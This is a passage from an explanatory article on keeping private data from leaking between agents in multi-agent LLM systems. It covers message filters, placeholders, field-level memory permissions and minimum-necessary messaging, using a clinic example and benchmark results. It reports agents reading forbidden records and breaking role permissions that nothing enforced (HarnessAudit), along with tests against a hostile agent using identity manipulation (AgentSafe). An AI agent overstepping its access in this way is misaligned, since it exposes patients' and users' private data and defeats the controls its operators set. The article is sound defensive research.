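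Suppose the clinic moves its agents into a group chat and adds a records agent that queries the database. The records agent posts Helen Marsh's record once, addressed to everyone. Maris treats the post as three messages, and each recipient gets its own version.

| Field | Scheduling agent | Insurance agent | Messaging agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh |
| Phone | Masked | Masked | 555-0142 |
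| Diagnosis | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| Insurance number | Masked | KX-40771 | Masked |
| Preferred times | Tuesday or Thursday mornings | Masked | Masked |

The rule for the insurance agent would look like this:

`NOT send_patient_record(sender, "insurance", name, phone, diagnosis, insurance_number, times)`

On its own, the formula forbids anyone from sending the insurance agent a patient record. The developer attaches the action "mask" to it and lists phone, diagnosis and times as the fields to hide. When a message matches the forbidden pattern, Maris blanks those fields and delivers the rest. If the action were "block", the insurance agent would receive nothing.

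Maris writes its rules in a temporal logic, a formal language that can also refer to when things happened. One rule for a hospital that contacts patients about screening requires a recent database query. In simplified form:

`send_outreach(agent, template, patients) IMPLIES ONCE within 3600 s: query_patients(analyst, condition, ages)`

If an agent queries the database at 9:00, another agent may send the messages at 9:50 but not at 10:05. This limit is meant to keep the hospital from contacting people who have opted out or changed their phone number since the query. Maris checks each proposed message by adding it to the log of past events and testing whether the longer log would break the rule.

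The tests of Maris used three sets of 20 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini running every agent. HospitalGPT contacts patients, OptiGuide answers questions about a coffee supply chain, and Travel Agent books flights and hotels. In the tests that restricted recipients, one hostile agent either only read what it received or also asked for more.

| Task suite | Rule | Violations without Maris | Violations with Maris | Task success |
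|---|---|---|---|---|
| HospitalGPT | Hide patient identities from two agents | 75% to 80% | 0% | 100% |
| HospitalGPT | Query within the past hour | Not reported | 0% | Not applicable |
| OptiGuide | Supplier's consent before access | Not reported | 0% | Not applicable |
| Travel Agent | Keep flight and hotel data apart | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel Agent | Customer's consent before analysis | Not reported | 0% | Not applicable |

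The three rules about timing and consent have no success rate because the test was designed to break their conditions, so Maris was supposed to stop the action. The evidence on task success therefore comes from only two of the suites, with none from OptiGuide.

Zero violations in 20 tasks is a good result, but it only rules out a true violation rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. The HospitalGPT test also counted a violation only if the exposed data matched the results of the database query, so it might have missed a vague remark about a patient's health.

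Maris added 4.87% to running time on average. The increase was 1.1% for OptiGuide, which needed three rule checks per query, and 9.3% for Travel Agent, which needed 61. Nothing was blocked in the timed tasks, and every message fitted its form on the first attempt. A system whose agents often had to rewrite messages would be slower, since each retry requires another call to the model.

In 2025 the developers presented Maris as control over message flows in AutoGen and LangChain. The temporal rules appear to be a later addition.

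### Placeholders

Masking can leave a recipient unable to do its job. If a message mentions two patients and both names are blank, the recipient cannot tell them apart. A reversible placeholder solves this by replacing each value with a consistent label, such as PHONE_1. The software keeps the real values in a table that the agents cannot read. The clinic's messaging agent could address its text to PHONE_1, and the interceptor would insert 555-0142 just before the request reached the SMS service.

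Chen and colleagues tested placeholders in a related setting. A person's device replaces private values with placeholders before sending a conversation to a memory system in the cloud, then restores the values when the answer comes back. The test used three memory systems and 615 questions about past conversations.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
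| Asterisks | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| Numbered labels without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Labels with a type | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |

Typed labels lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while plain asterisks lowered it by between 17 and 42 points. Part of that difference comes from the design of the test, because some questions asked for private values that a system could not restore after replacing them with asterisks. The comparison between labels with and without a type is fairer, and there, including the type raised accuracy by four or five points.

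How well typed labels work depends on how accurately the private passages are found. When Chen and colleagues kept the typed labels but used GPT-5.2 to find the passages, accuracy on Mem0 fell from 67.9% to 32.2%.

Their test did not involve messages between agents, which raise further problems. A person is entitled to see all of their own data, so the device can restore every value, but among agents somebody must decide who may turn each label back into a value. Labels also reveal some information, since anyone who reads DIAGNOSIS_1 learns that the patient has a diagnosis. And an agent cannot reason about a value it does not have, so it can pass on BIRTHDATE_1 but cannot work out whether the patient is old enough for a screening program.

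RECONS can instead encrypt a value while keeping its original format, so that other software doesn't reject it. This needs care with phone numbers, because if the interceptor failed to decrypt one before the clinic sent its text message, the message might go to a stranger.

### Who writes the rules

Every design so far relies on someone to specify what each agent may receive. Critics reasonably object that this takes a lot of work and is easy to get wrong. In the Travel Agent test, Maris needed eight rules just to keep two agents from seeing each other's customer data and bookings. In Kachuee and colleagues' MAS-Guard, the application's owner must describe each agent's role and permitted inputs and outputs, and specify which agents may communicate.

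Even specialists can find it difficult to decide which fields a task requires. The pairs of experts who chose AgentLeak's allowed sets reached agreement scores of 0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is substantial agreement, but the experts still disagreed about some fields.

Language models can write some of the rules. Maris's developers gave GPT-4o two requirements in plain English and asked it to turn each one into a rule ten times. All 20 rules were valid formulas and caught the violations in the test logs, but one also blocked legitimate work because the model had left out a pair of quotation marks.

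A valid formula can still fail to do what its author intended, and two of Maris's own rules have this problem. The hospital's rule requires a patient query within the past hour, but that query need not have returned the patients being messaged. A search for people with osteoporosis at 9:30 would allow messages at 9:45 to diabetes patients whose details came from yesterday's search. In OptiGuide, the consent rule blocks access if a supplier has ever withdrawn consent, even if the supplier later consents again. Testing with a few sample logs would find these errors only if someone had thought to include such cases.

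Maris's published rules are prohibitions, so a new type of message passes until someone writes a rule against it. Ogundoyin and Ikram instead treated any field without a rule as forbidden. That is safer for patients, but legitimate work can't proceed if someone forgets to write a rule it needs.

### What forms leave out

The other common objection is that forms limit what agents can tell each other. Helen Marsh might mention that she cannot climb stairs, or that her daughter will be interpreting for her. If the appointment message has no field for such details, the scheduling agent must leave them out or put them in a field meant for something else.

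A developer can add a field for notes, but a type check only confirms that a note is text. An agent could write her phone number or a remark about her diabetes there, and a rule that masks the phone and diagnosis fields would miss it. The detection problem then returns, but only for that field. It seems sensible to combine the two methods, using forms for routine data and a judge to read the notes.

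Maris's tests are somewhat reassuring because GPT-4o-mini never failed to produce a valid message in the timed runs. However, a language model generated the test requests from the applications' own sample queries, so few of them were probably unusual. A fairer test would use real requests from patients and count how often the message format had no place for information an agent needed to send.

### Attaching a filter to existing frameworks

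El Yagoubi and colleagues tested versions of LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT that are now old. None had a dedicated filter for messages between agents. A developer can often still add an interceptor if the framework lets outside code stop a message before delivery.

| Framework | Where an interceptor can attach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen | The group chat's broadcast step, or each agent's reply function | Built for Maris |
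| LangGraph | Wrappers around each agent and the links between them | Built for Maris |
| A2A, a protocol for agents on separate systems | Outgoing requests and incoming messages | Built for Maris |
| CrewAI | Messages and memory writes | Built for the AgentLeak prototype |
| LangChain | Messages and memory writes | Built for the AgentLeak prototype |
| LlamaIndex | Callbacks, which run outside code when an event occurs | Proposed for Maris |

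A hook must run at the right moment to filter messages between agents. Maris's developers suggest CrewAI's "before kickoff" hook as one place to attach their monitor. That hook runs before the agents start work, so a monitor attached there could clean the original request but would not check later messages. In AG2, the developers had to replace parts of the framework's classes, and a team that does the same must check its changes whenever the framework is updated. Some agents run on other companies' systems, where a developer cannot add code. MAS-Guard checks those agents only at the points where they exchange data with the rest of the system.

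The need for a filter differs by framework too. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured leakage, excluding disclosures that the rules allowed, of 43.4% in AutoGen and between 21.0% and 25.5% in LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI. It was below 0.7% in Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK.

Data can also pass between agents through shared state. Ogundoyin and Ikram arranged seven agents in a hierarchy and compared agents that could receive a value directly with agents that could get it only through an intermediary. In AutoGen, private data reached new agents in 34.0% of runs when at least one of them was a single step away and in 2.8% when all of them were further away. In LangGraph, the two rates were similar, at 55.9% and 60.3%. The likely reason is that AutoGen's agents must repeat a value in each new message, while LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state that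 later agents can read. A filter that inspected only messages would not stop agents from reading data there.

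## The view that agents should read only the memory fields they need

A permission rule on shared memory limits what agents can read there, which a message filter does not check. In the clinic, the messaging agent read Helen Marsh's diagnosis and insurance number in the insurance agent's note about her cover. Under field-level access control, it would have received only her name and "cover active".

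Supporters argue that an agent cannot leak what it never read. It cannot paste an unread diagnosis into a message, repeat it in a log, or be tricked into revealing it. The rule also doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because ordinary software applies it before the model receives any text. A message filter has to recognize private content however the agent words it, whereas a memory rule can use labels attached to the data beforehand.

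According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private data, or give each agent a separate store, which stops agents from building on each other's work. The survey calls database-style access lists for natural-language memories a natural but unexplored solution, although Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues had already proposed a system of this kind in *Collaborative Memory* (2025). *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory for several users and agents, found little leakage in its tests but warns that this does not justify deploying shared memory without access control.

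The rule protects only data that agents read from the memory. The scheduling agent received Helen Marsh's whole record from the patient database, and if the database tool doesn't enforce the permissions, the agent can still paste all five fields into a message.

### How the check works

For the note on insurance cover, a memory service with field-level permissions would go through these steps:

1. The insurance agent submits its result. The service confirms that this agent may write to the "cover status" field.
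2. The service attaches an owner (Helen Marsh's case), a visibility list (the agents that may read each field) and a source (the insurer's reply). A record of where data came from is called provenance.
3. The messaging agent asks about the cover. The service takes the agent's identity from its login credentials, because an agent could write any name in the request itself.
4. The service sets aside everything the messaging agent may not read.
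5. It searches the remaining data for text relevant to the request.
6. It returns a filtered view, which here contains Helen Marsh's name and "cover active".
7. When the visit is over, the clinic withdraws the permission or deletes the entry.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. Agent memory usually finds relevant text by similarity search, which converts the request and every entry into lists of numbers and returns the closest matches. Suppose it returns five entries and the messaging agent may read only one of them. A filter that runs after the search leaves the agent with that one entry, even if the sixth closest was permitted and useful. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a developer guide from the database company Neo4j, warns that filtering a limited page of results can miss relevant entries and does not create an access-control boundary. It adds that storing a user's identity alongside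 an entry does not ensure that every read checks that identity.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, write the safer order as two formulas:

C(a) = {m ∈ M : CanRead(a, m) = 1}

Score(m, q, a) = s(m, q) × ρ(m, a)

The first step keeps only the entries m in memory M that agent a may read. The second ranks those entries by their similarity s to the query q, multiplied by a trust score ρ that reflects where each entry came from. The first step removes forbidden entries entirely because lowering their scores might not keep them out. If a forbidden entry had a similarity of 0.9 and the software halved its score, it would still rank above a permitted entry at 0.4.

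Writing to memory needs rules too, because agents store derived facts, which are statements inferred or summarized from what they have read. A derived fact can reveal private data without quoting it. In MAP-Graph, a new entry inherits only the permissions that all its sources share. If the scheduling and insurance agents may read one source, and the scheduling and messaging agents may read another, only the scheduling agent may read a summary of both. If the sources have no reader in common, only the agent that wrote the summary may read it. But if none of the sources has a permission list, every agent on the task may read the summary, even if the developer simply forgot to label the data.

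Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it. MAP-Graph makes a revoked source unreadable and immediately recalculates the permissions of entries that cite it directly. A summary of a summary is less protected because the check on reading does not go through every ancestor, so a revoked source further back may only lower the entry's ranking. A second check, before an agent acts on what it has read, is meant to catch such cases. Neither check can remove text from the working context of an agent that has already read it.

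### Stores, records and fields

Access control can apply to a whole store, a record or a field. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) controls access to a whole store. It gives each person in a shared workspace one of three roles. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can load and query the contents, including all the underlying data, but not change them.

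Control by record would let the clinic keep the messaging agent from reading other patients' records. But the agent needs Helen Marsh's phone number, so the clinic would have to share her whole record or none of it. Control by field would let the clinic share only the fields the agent needs. The table below adds two fields that the agents fill in themselves.

| Field | Scheduling agent | Insurance agent | Messaging agent |
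|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Read | Read | Read |
| Phone | None | None | Read |
| Diagnosis | None | None | None |
| Insurance number | None | Read | None |
| Preferred times | Read and write | None | None |
| Cover status | Read | Read and write | Read |
| Appointment time | Read and write | None | Read |

With these rules in force, the messaging agent could still send its text but could not read the diagnosis or the insurance number.

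Suppose Helen Marsh's preferred times field reads "mornings only, because of dialysis". The scheduling agent may read that field, so the service returns the whole sentence, which reveals that her kidneys are failing. Every check worked correctly, but the table only controls which fields an agent can read, and the text in this field included a protected fact. If the agent then copies the sentence into the appointment time field, the messaging agent can read it too.

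The clinic could replace the free text with a menu of days and half-days, which leaves no room for a reason but also loses harmless details, as Maris's message forms do. Another option is declassification, the deliberate release of a limited fact derived from protected data. Software could store "mornings only" in the open field and move the reason to a field that no agent may read. This requires recognizing that "dialysis" is medical information, so it is prone to the same detection errors as message filters. Checking an entry once, when it is written, takes less work than checking every message that repeats it, but a mistake at that point exposes the fact to every later reader.

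### How the published designs differ

Few published designs control access to individual fields. Maris has rules for fields, but they apply to messages rather than memory. Most of the memory systems allow or deny access to whole entries.

Rezazadeh and colleagues use two graphs that can change over time, one linking users to agents and the other linking agents to resources such as databases. Each user has a private memory, and a shared memory holds fragments that others may see. Every fragment has a permanent record of the agents and resources that contributed to it, so the system can check old fragments against current permissions. If the clinic revoked an agent's access to the insurer's database, the agent could also lose access to memories that came from that database. Read rules can return a transformed version of a fragment. This comes closest to field-level control, since a transformation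 could remove the diagnosis and keep the phone number, but the permissions still apply to users, agents and resources.

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents and information by security level. An agent at level 3 may read anything at level 3 or below. This suits a military-style hierarchy but cannot express the clinic's table, where the insurance agent may read the insurance number but not the phone number, and the messaging agent may read the phone number but not the insurance number. The first rule requires the phone number to have the higher level and the second requires the insurance number to have it, so no ranking satisfies both.

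AgentSafe's message rule is also odd. As written, the formulas let an agent send messages only to agents at its own level or below, and the check before storage uses the sender's level. A rule meant to prevent leaks would check the recipient. The experiments tested resistance to one hostile agent among seven and didn't measure ordinary over-sharing between honest agents. With AgentSafe, the system resisted 85.9% of attacks that exploited confused permissions at turn 5 and 82.5% at turn 50, compared with 50.3% and 55.0% without it. Resistance to identity manipulation fell from 77.5% to 45.8% between turns 5 and 50, but remained above the unprotected system's 23.1%.

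EPEAgent, another design from 2025, also filters context when agents retrieve it, passing each agent only the material relevant to its task. Relevance is a different test from permission. For example, the diagnosis is arguably relevant to an insurance check, but the insurance agent doesn't need it.

Xu's *Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) goes further. Every message between agents has seven fixed fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. The recipient's software compares each field with the agent's existing knowledge, gives more weight to the fields that matter for its role, and decides whether to accept the message. The agent then stores its own restatement of the content, with a link to the original. The protocol therefore works at field level, but its fields are categories of meaning, not items of personal data. "Type 2 diabetes" would probably go under "issue",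 and an agent that found it useful would keep it. Xu reports working deployments, including a training-data project run by three Claude agents, but no leak rate.

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, have a language model label each memory as private or public, and the search index then excludes other users' private memories before it looks for matches. The rule is short:

V(u, m) = (m is public) or (m is private and u owns m)

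Access under AIM depends on the user, not the agent. The clinic's three agents all work on Helen Marsh's behalf, so all three could read everything private to her. AIM would keep her diagnosis from another patient, but it would not stop the over-sharing in the booking.

On a test set of 672 interactions with 93 invented users, the models gave the right label 89.5% to 96.0% of the time. These figures don't separate two very different mistakes. A wrong "private" label hides a useful fact from others, while a wrong "public" label shows a private fact to everybody. The main results do not include a leak rate. Only the user who created a memory may change or delete it, but anyone can add a false public one.

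### Rules that a live service failed to apply

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests MemClaw, a commercial memory service that their group built. MemClaw assigns each row a scope, such as one agent, one team or the whole customer organization. It looks for similar rows and then applies the policy.

The test had four teams of six agents. One agent in each team wrote two secrets, one for its team and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, making 192 attempts, 164 of them forbidden. The search returned the forbidden row in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (43.9%) and missed the permitted row in 4 of the 28 permitted cases.

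Margalit and colleagues describe the 164 attempts as attempts to cross team boundaries, but the design implies that 20 of them came from teammates looking for a private secret. Even if all 20 succeeded, at least 52 of the 72 leaks crossed a team boundary. In a separate experiment on how 40 facts spread, agents from other teams never found the fact in 80 attempts, while teammates found it in 117 of 120. The two results are hard to reconcile, though the leakage test used a key that was valid for the whole organization, which may explain part of the difference.

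A second fault was in the code that let an agent fetch a row directly by its identifier, which checked only whether the agent belonged to the right organization. The service had the agent's identity but did not use it in this check, so an agent with a low trust level could read another team's row. The developers fixed this within a day, and the service blocked all 36 attempts of this kind in a retest. With no failures in 36 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.6%.

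A permission check protects data only if every route to the data goes through it. A message interceptor must meet the same condition to be a reference monitor. Here, a written policy and correctly labelled rows were not enough to protect the data. The service was not compared with another memory system, so the figures apply only to that service at the time of the test.

### What the permission filter changed in MAP-Graph

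Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They generated 2,700 synthetic tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research assistance. Each task had four agents in a fixed order and ended with a proposed action. Depending on the task, the correct decision was to allow the action, block it, remove some content or verify the evidence again. All agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

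| Memory system | Unauthorized reads that succeeded | Task success | Exact decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store without permissions | 100% | 67.3% | 40.9% |
| Adapted Collaborative Memory | 43.1% | 69.1% | 41.9% |
| Labels on each record, no ancestry | 43.1% | 74.7% | 46.4% |
| MAP-Graph | 0% | 95.0% | 72.7% |
| MAP-Graph without its permission filter | 100% | 96.0% | 78.6% |

The first column covers only attempted reads, so 100% means that every observed attempt succeeded. Adapted Collaborative Memory and the system with plain labels have identical rates, probably because both missed restrictions that a summary should have inherited from its sources. The adaptation reproduces only the core of Collaborative Memory, so its 43.1% is not a fair measure of the original.

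In the last row, removing the filter slightly improved task success and raised exact decisions by about six points, because the restricted records contained helpful information. A developer who looked only at completed work would have removed the filter and allowed every unauthorized read. The later check on actions stopped most misuse of that information, but only after the agents had read it.

Task success is a generous measure here because it counts any cautious response as correct when the action should not go ahead. This applied to 1,740 of the 2,700 tasks, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 64.4%. The tasks follow templates, and each system ran once. The tasks also came with the permissions, as in the RECONS test.

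### GATEMEM

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests memory access under less tidy rules. In its 91 episodes, people share one assistant in a hospital, office, school or household. An average episode has 13 people and 223 turns, during which facts change, people gain or lose permissions, and some ask the assistant to forget things. Of the benchmark's 2,218 questions, 728 test whether the assistant helps people allowed to know the answer, 727 test whether it withholds information from people who aren't, and 763 test whether it has forgotten what someone asked it to delete. The requesters are people, not agents, so the results apply to agent teams only by analogy.

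The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with three kinds of memory. Plain retrieval fetches relevant earlier turns, policy-aware retrieval also uses the requester's identity and the access rules, and full history gives the model the whole episode.

| Setting | Useful answers: plain | Policy-aware | Full history | Access violations: plain | Policy-aware | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 64.8% | 37.1% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
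| Office | 74.0% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 29.8% | 19.9% | 33.9% |
| Education | 32.8% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 12.8% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Household | 51.1% | 39.1% | 73.4% | 19.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |

Policy-aware retrieval reduced violations in all four settings but gave fewer useful answers in three of them. In the medical setting, it even withheld the current medication card from a pharmacist.

The full-history results in the medical setting weaken the case for access control. A model given the full history committed about as many violations as one with policy-aware retrieval and gave more than twice as many useful answers. This may be because permissions in these episodes change in the course of ordinary conversation, so a system that retrieves only a few turns can miss the one in which a patient withdrew consent. In the office setting, however, full history led to far more violations than policy-aware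 retrieval.

The filter helped weaker models more. In the medical setting, it reduced violations with GPT-4o-mini from 58.9% to 17.2%, a drop of 42 percentage points, compared with 14 points for GPT-5.4 and only 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the household setting, violations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose slightly.

Policy-aware retrieval still let some protected content through, so these results do not refute the claim that an agent cannot leak what it never read. Some failures also came from the answers themselves. When a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, one memory system labelled its answer "redacted" and then confirmed which it was, which *GATEMEM* counts as a leak. *GATEMEM* also counts a wrong choice of action as a violation even if no private detail appears, so its rates do not measure leaks alone.

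Deletion was unreliable too. With GPT-5.4 and policy-aware retrieval, the assistant revealed deleted information in 4.0% of medical questions and 16.1% of education questions. Yes-or-no questions were a common cause, since a model can confirm a deleted instruction that the questioner already suspects. *GATEMEM* tests only whether the assistant reveals deleted information, so a system could pass even if its database still contained all of it.

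### Whether agents respect permissions that nothing enforces

Access control would add little if agents kept to their roles without enforcement. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with HarnessAudit, which records everything agents do and checks it against role-based permissions after the run. Its 210 tasks cover eight areas, including healthcare and finance, and contain ordinary requests alongside tempting but forbidden records. A score of 1 means the agents broke no rules, and serious violations lower the score more than minor ones.

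| What the rules cover | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Access to files, records and fields | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Information shared between agents | Not applicable | 0.58 |
| Which agents may communicate | Not applicable | 0.84 |

Agents were better at choosing whom to talk to than what to tell them. They also tended to pick a suitable tool but apply it to the wrong record. Tool permissions alone would not prevent this.

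The multi-agent scores probably come from a subset of systems, because resource access across the ten main configurations averages only 0.32, ranging from 0.14 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could not see the audit rules during the run, so they may have committed some violations without knowing a boundary existed. The benchmark shows that agents often violate permissions that are not enforced, but it did not test whether the tasks would still have been achievable with enforcement.

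### Tasks that need an unexpected field

Critics of fixed permissions reply that nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. Suppose the insurer starts asking for a diagnosis code before it confirms cover. A person handling the booking would ask the doctor, but the clinic's permission table bars the insurance agent from reading the diagnosis, so the booking stops.

An agent can also request access to one field for one purpose, if the developer provides a way. A member of staff or a fixed rule could then grant access that expires when the booking is complete. The time-varying graphs in *Collaborative Memory* allow for such changes. In other cases, declassification gives the agent what it needs without access to the field. If diabetes patients need a longer appointment, for example, the scheduling agent can read "40 minutes" without seeing the diagnosis.

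Both solutions take effort, and requests for access slow the work down. A developer tired of stalled bookings may give every agent access to every field, and the rules then no longer restrict anything.

HarnessAudit offers some support for each side. The systems that completed more work tended to break more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 0.82 for task completion and 0.21 for resource access, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.71. This pattern might suggest that hard tasks require broad access, though most of the extra access was probably unnecessary, because Liu and colleagues had people check that each task was solvable and had clear boundaries. The reviewers could check this because they knew every task beforehand. A clinic that books the same kind of visit hundreds of times a month also knows its tasks in advance, and it can correct its table when a booking stalls. If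 an agent team takes on a new kind of request each day, a fixed table will either block legitimate work or grant more access than most requests need.

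## The view that agents should send only what the task requires

An agent can reveal too much about a record it is allowed to read, so some researchers want to control the messages themselves. They think that before an agent sends anything, the system should pick the least revealing message that still lets the recipient do its job.

Filtering out the private words may not be enough. At Helen Marsh's workplace, one agent can read staff calendars and another, the coordinator, arranges meetings. Suppose she has dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons. The coordinator asks when she could meet for an hour. The calendar agent strips the titles from her appointments and sends her free times for the next month:

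- Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays: 9:00 to 12:00
- Tuesdays and Thursdays: 9:00 to 17:00

The list of free times is a derived fact that mentions no illness, so a filter would find nothing to mask. But dialysis patients commonly have sessions of about four hours, three times a week, so a manager who reads the coordinator's log could guess the treatment from the free times. The coordinator needed only one time that works, such as Thursday at 10:00.

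### What a recipient can guess

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often replies give away a secret in this way. They gave an assistant a memory containing an invented person's background and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, for example about a conference hotel, and a second model read the reply and guessed what was private about the sender. The researchers scored only tasks that did not require the sensitive records, and subtracted the rate at which the second model named the attribute when those records were absent.

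The table shows the results when the prompt told the assistant not to overshare.

| Model | Reply names the attribute | First guess correct | One of three guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

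A case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Even so, GPT-6.1-Sol would have scored perfectly on a check for explicit mentions.

Most of the clues were in requests that nobody had asked the assistant to make. For a user with diabetes, the assistant might request a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. For a pregnant user, it might mention pasteurized food and an aisle seat. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, which meets the same need and reveals less.

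Deleting the name of each condition from the records only reduced the share of cases in which the guesser's first guess was correct from 21.0% to 20.6% with GPT-6.1-Sol. This is a problem for field-level access control, because hiding a field called "diagnosis" does little if the agent can still read that the patient buys insulin. The replies in this test went to outside people, but another agent or anyone reading a log could make the same guess.

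### How MNC chooses a message

*MNC*, short for Minimum-Necessary Communication, turns the principle into a procedure. For Helen Marsh's meeting, it would work like this:

1. The application supplies a list of candidate messages for this kind of request.
2. A validator drops any candidate that contains a forbidden field or does not give the recipient enough to finish its task.
3. A risk model scores the remaining candidates, and the software picks the one with the lowest score.
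4. The software attaches a contract to the chosen message. A reference monitor checks the contract whenever an agent sends, forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the message.

The risk scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Enough to fix a time? | Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her calendar, with the reason for each absence | Yes | 0.95 | Dropped, forbidden field |
| All her free times for the month | Yes | 0.60 | Passed over |
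| "Thursday at 10:00 works" | Yes | 0.05 | Sent |
| "She is busy this month" | No | 0.02 | Dropped, insufficient |

Without the validator, the software would choose the last candidate, since an unhelpful message is usually the safest one. The selection rule is:

d* = argmin R(d; H, Z) over d ∈ D_c, subject to valid_c(d) = 1 and need(d, p, r) = 1

Here D_c is the list of candidates and R is the estimated risk of sending message d, given the earlier disclosures H and the public context Z. The two conditions require, in order, that the message comply with the contract and that it be enough for recipient r to carry out purpose p.

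The contract has six parts, written c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ).

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Purpose | Arrange one meeting |
| r | Recipient | The coordinator |
| F | Fields it may contain | Available times |
| ℓ | Lifetime | One turn |
| φ | Where it may go next, including logs and other agents | Nowhere |
| μ | Whether an agent may store it in memory | No |

Agents rewrite what they receive, so the contract also has to cover anything they make from the message. A derived object with contract terms F′, φ′, ℓ′ and μ′ must satisfy:

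F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ

A message derived from another may have no more fields or destinations than the original, and it may not expire later. For example, if a message containing Helen Marsh's available time may not be stored in memory, then a coordinator's summary of the week's meetings that includes that time may not be stored there either. This depends on the software recognizing that the summary came from the original message.

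Sometimes no candidate is both sufficient and safe. One version of the system then passes the private computation to a trusted broker, which returns only the result. If that isn't possible, the system sends nothing or asks the user for approval.

### What the main test measured

The main test used 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents coordinate while holding private information. Each scenario ran on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), giving 600 runs per policy. To measure leakage, the researchers trained or prompted five attackers to guess the private fact. An attacker's extra accuracy is its accuracy with access to the internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory, minus its accuracy from the public output alone. The table gives the highest extra accuracy among the five attackers.

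| Policy | Task success | Attacker's extra accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Reference monitor alone | 40.2% | 24.6 points |
| Rewritten text, no enforcement | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Fixed short receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a disclosure budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

MNC removed most of the attacker's advantage and completed more tasks than raw sharing, with a 95% interval of 15.1 to 23.6 points for the gain in task success. It also used 23% fewer tokens per run. Such a gain in task success is unusual for a privacy defence, and it likely arose because small models perform better with short, structured messages. A current frontier model, which handles long messages well, might gain much less.

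The fixed receipt, a short message with a set format that gives a result without the reasons, is the most informative comparison. It involves no contract and no choice among candidates, yet it matched MNC on privacy and came within four points of it on task success. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from replacing free text with short structured messages, which a developer can do without the rest of the system.

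The rewritten-text policy is meant to show what happens when agents send the same short text as MNC without a contract, but its task completion rate was 24 points lower than MNC's. Identical wording can't explain a gap that large, so this result is a poor guide to what the contract adds.

The broker also helped less than intended. Agents delegated in 48.6% of runs, but the coordinator often failed to use the broker's answer in its plan. Replanning failures rose from 102 with the basic system to 293 with the broker.

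### Controlling what happens to a message afterwards

A second test used the same text throughout and changed only the enforcement. Agents tried to deliver a message to its proper recipient, which the contract allowed. They also tried to forward it, log it externally, store it permanently or retrieve it after it had expired, and the contract did not allow any of these actions.

| Policy | Forbidden uses that succeeded | Permitted deliveries that succeeded |
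|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Rewritten text, no enforcement | 99.9% | 100% |
| Reference monitor alone | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| MNC | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The design almost guarantees the 99.9% figure, since nothing about text prevents an agent from copying it. The result still matters because a message that is harmless in one place can do harm in another. The coordinator learns very little from "Thursday at 10:00 works", but a year of such messages in permanent memory would show which afternoons Helen Marsh never accepts.

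An ordinary reference monitor did nearly as well as MNC here, but it barely reduced leakage in the main test because it did not select what to send. The fixed receipt reduced leakage in the main test but failed here, where 95.4% of forbidden uses succeeded. A developer might get most of MNC's protection by combining the two, though neither test included that combination.

### Harmless answers that add up

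Sending one time slot instead of a whole calendar works well if the coordinator asks only once. But if it asks about each of 40 slots in turn, the answers together give it the list of free times that the calendar agent was trying not to send.

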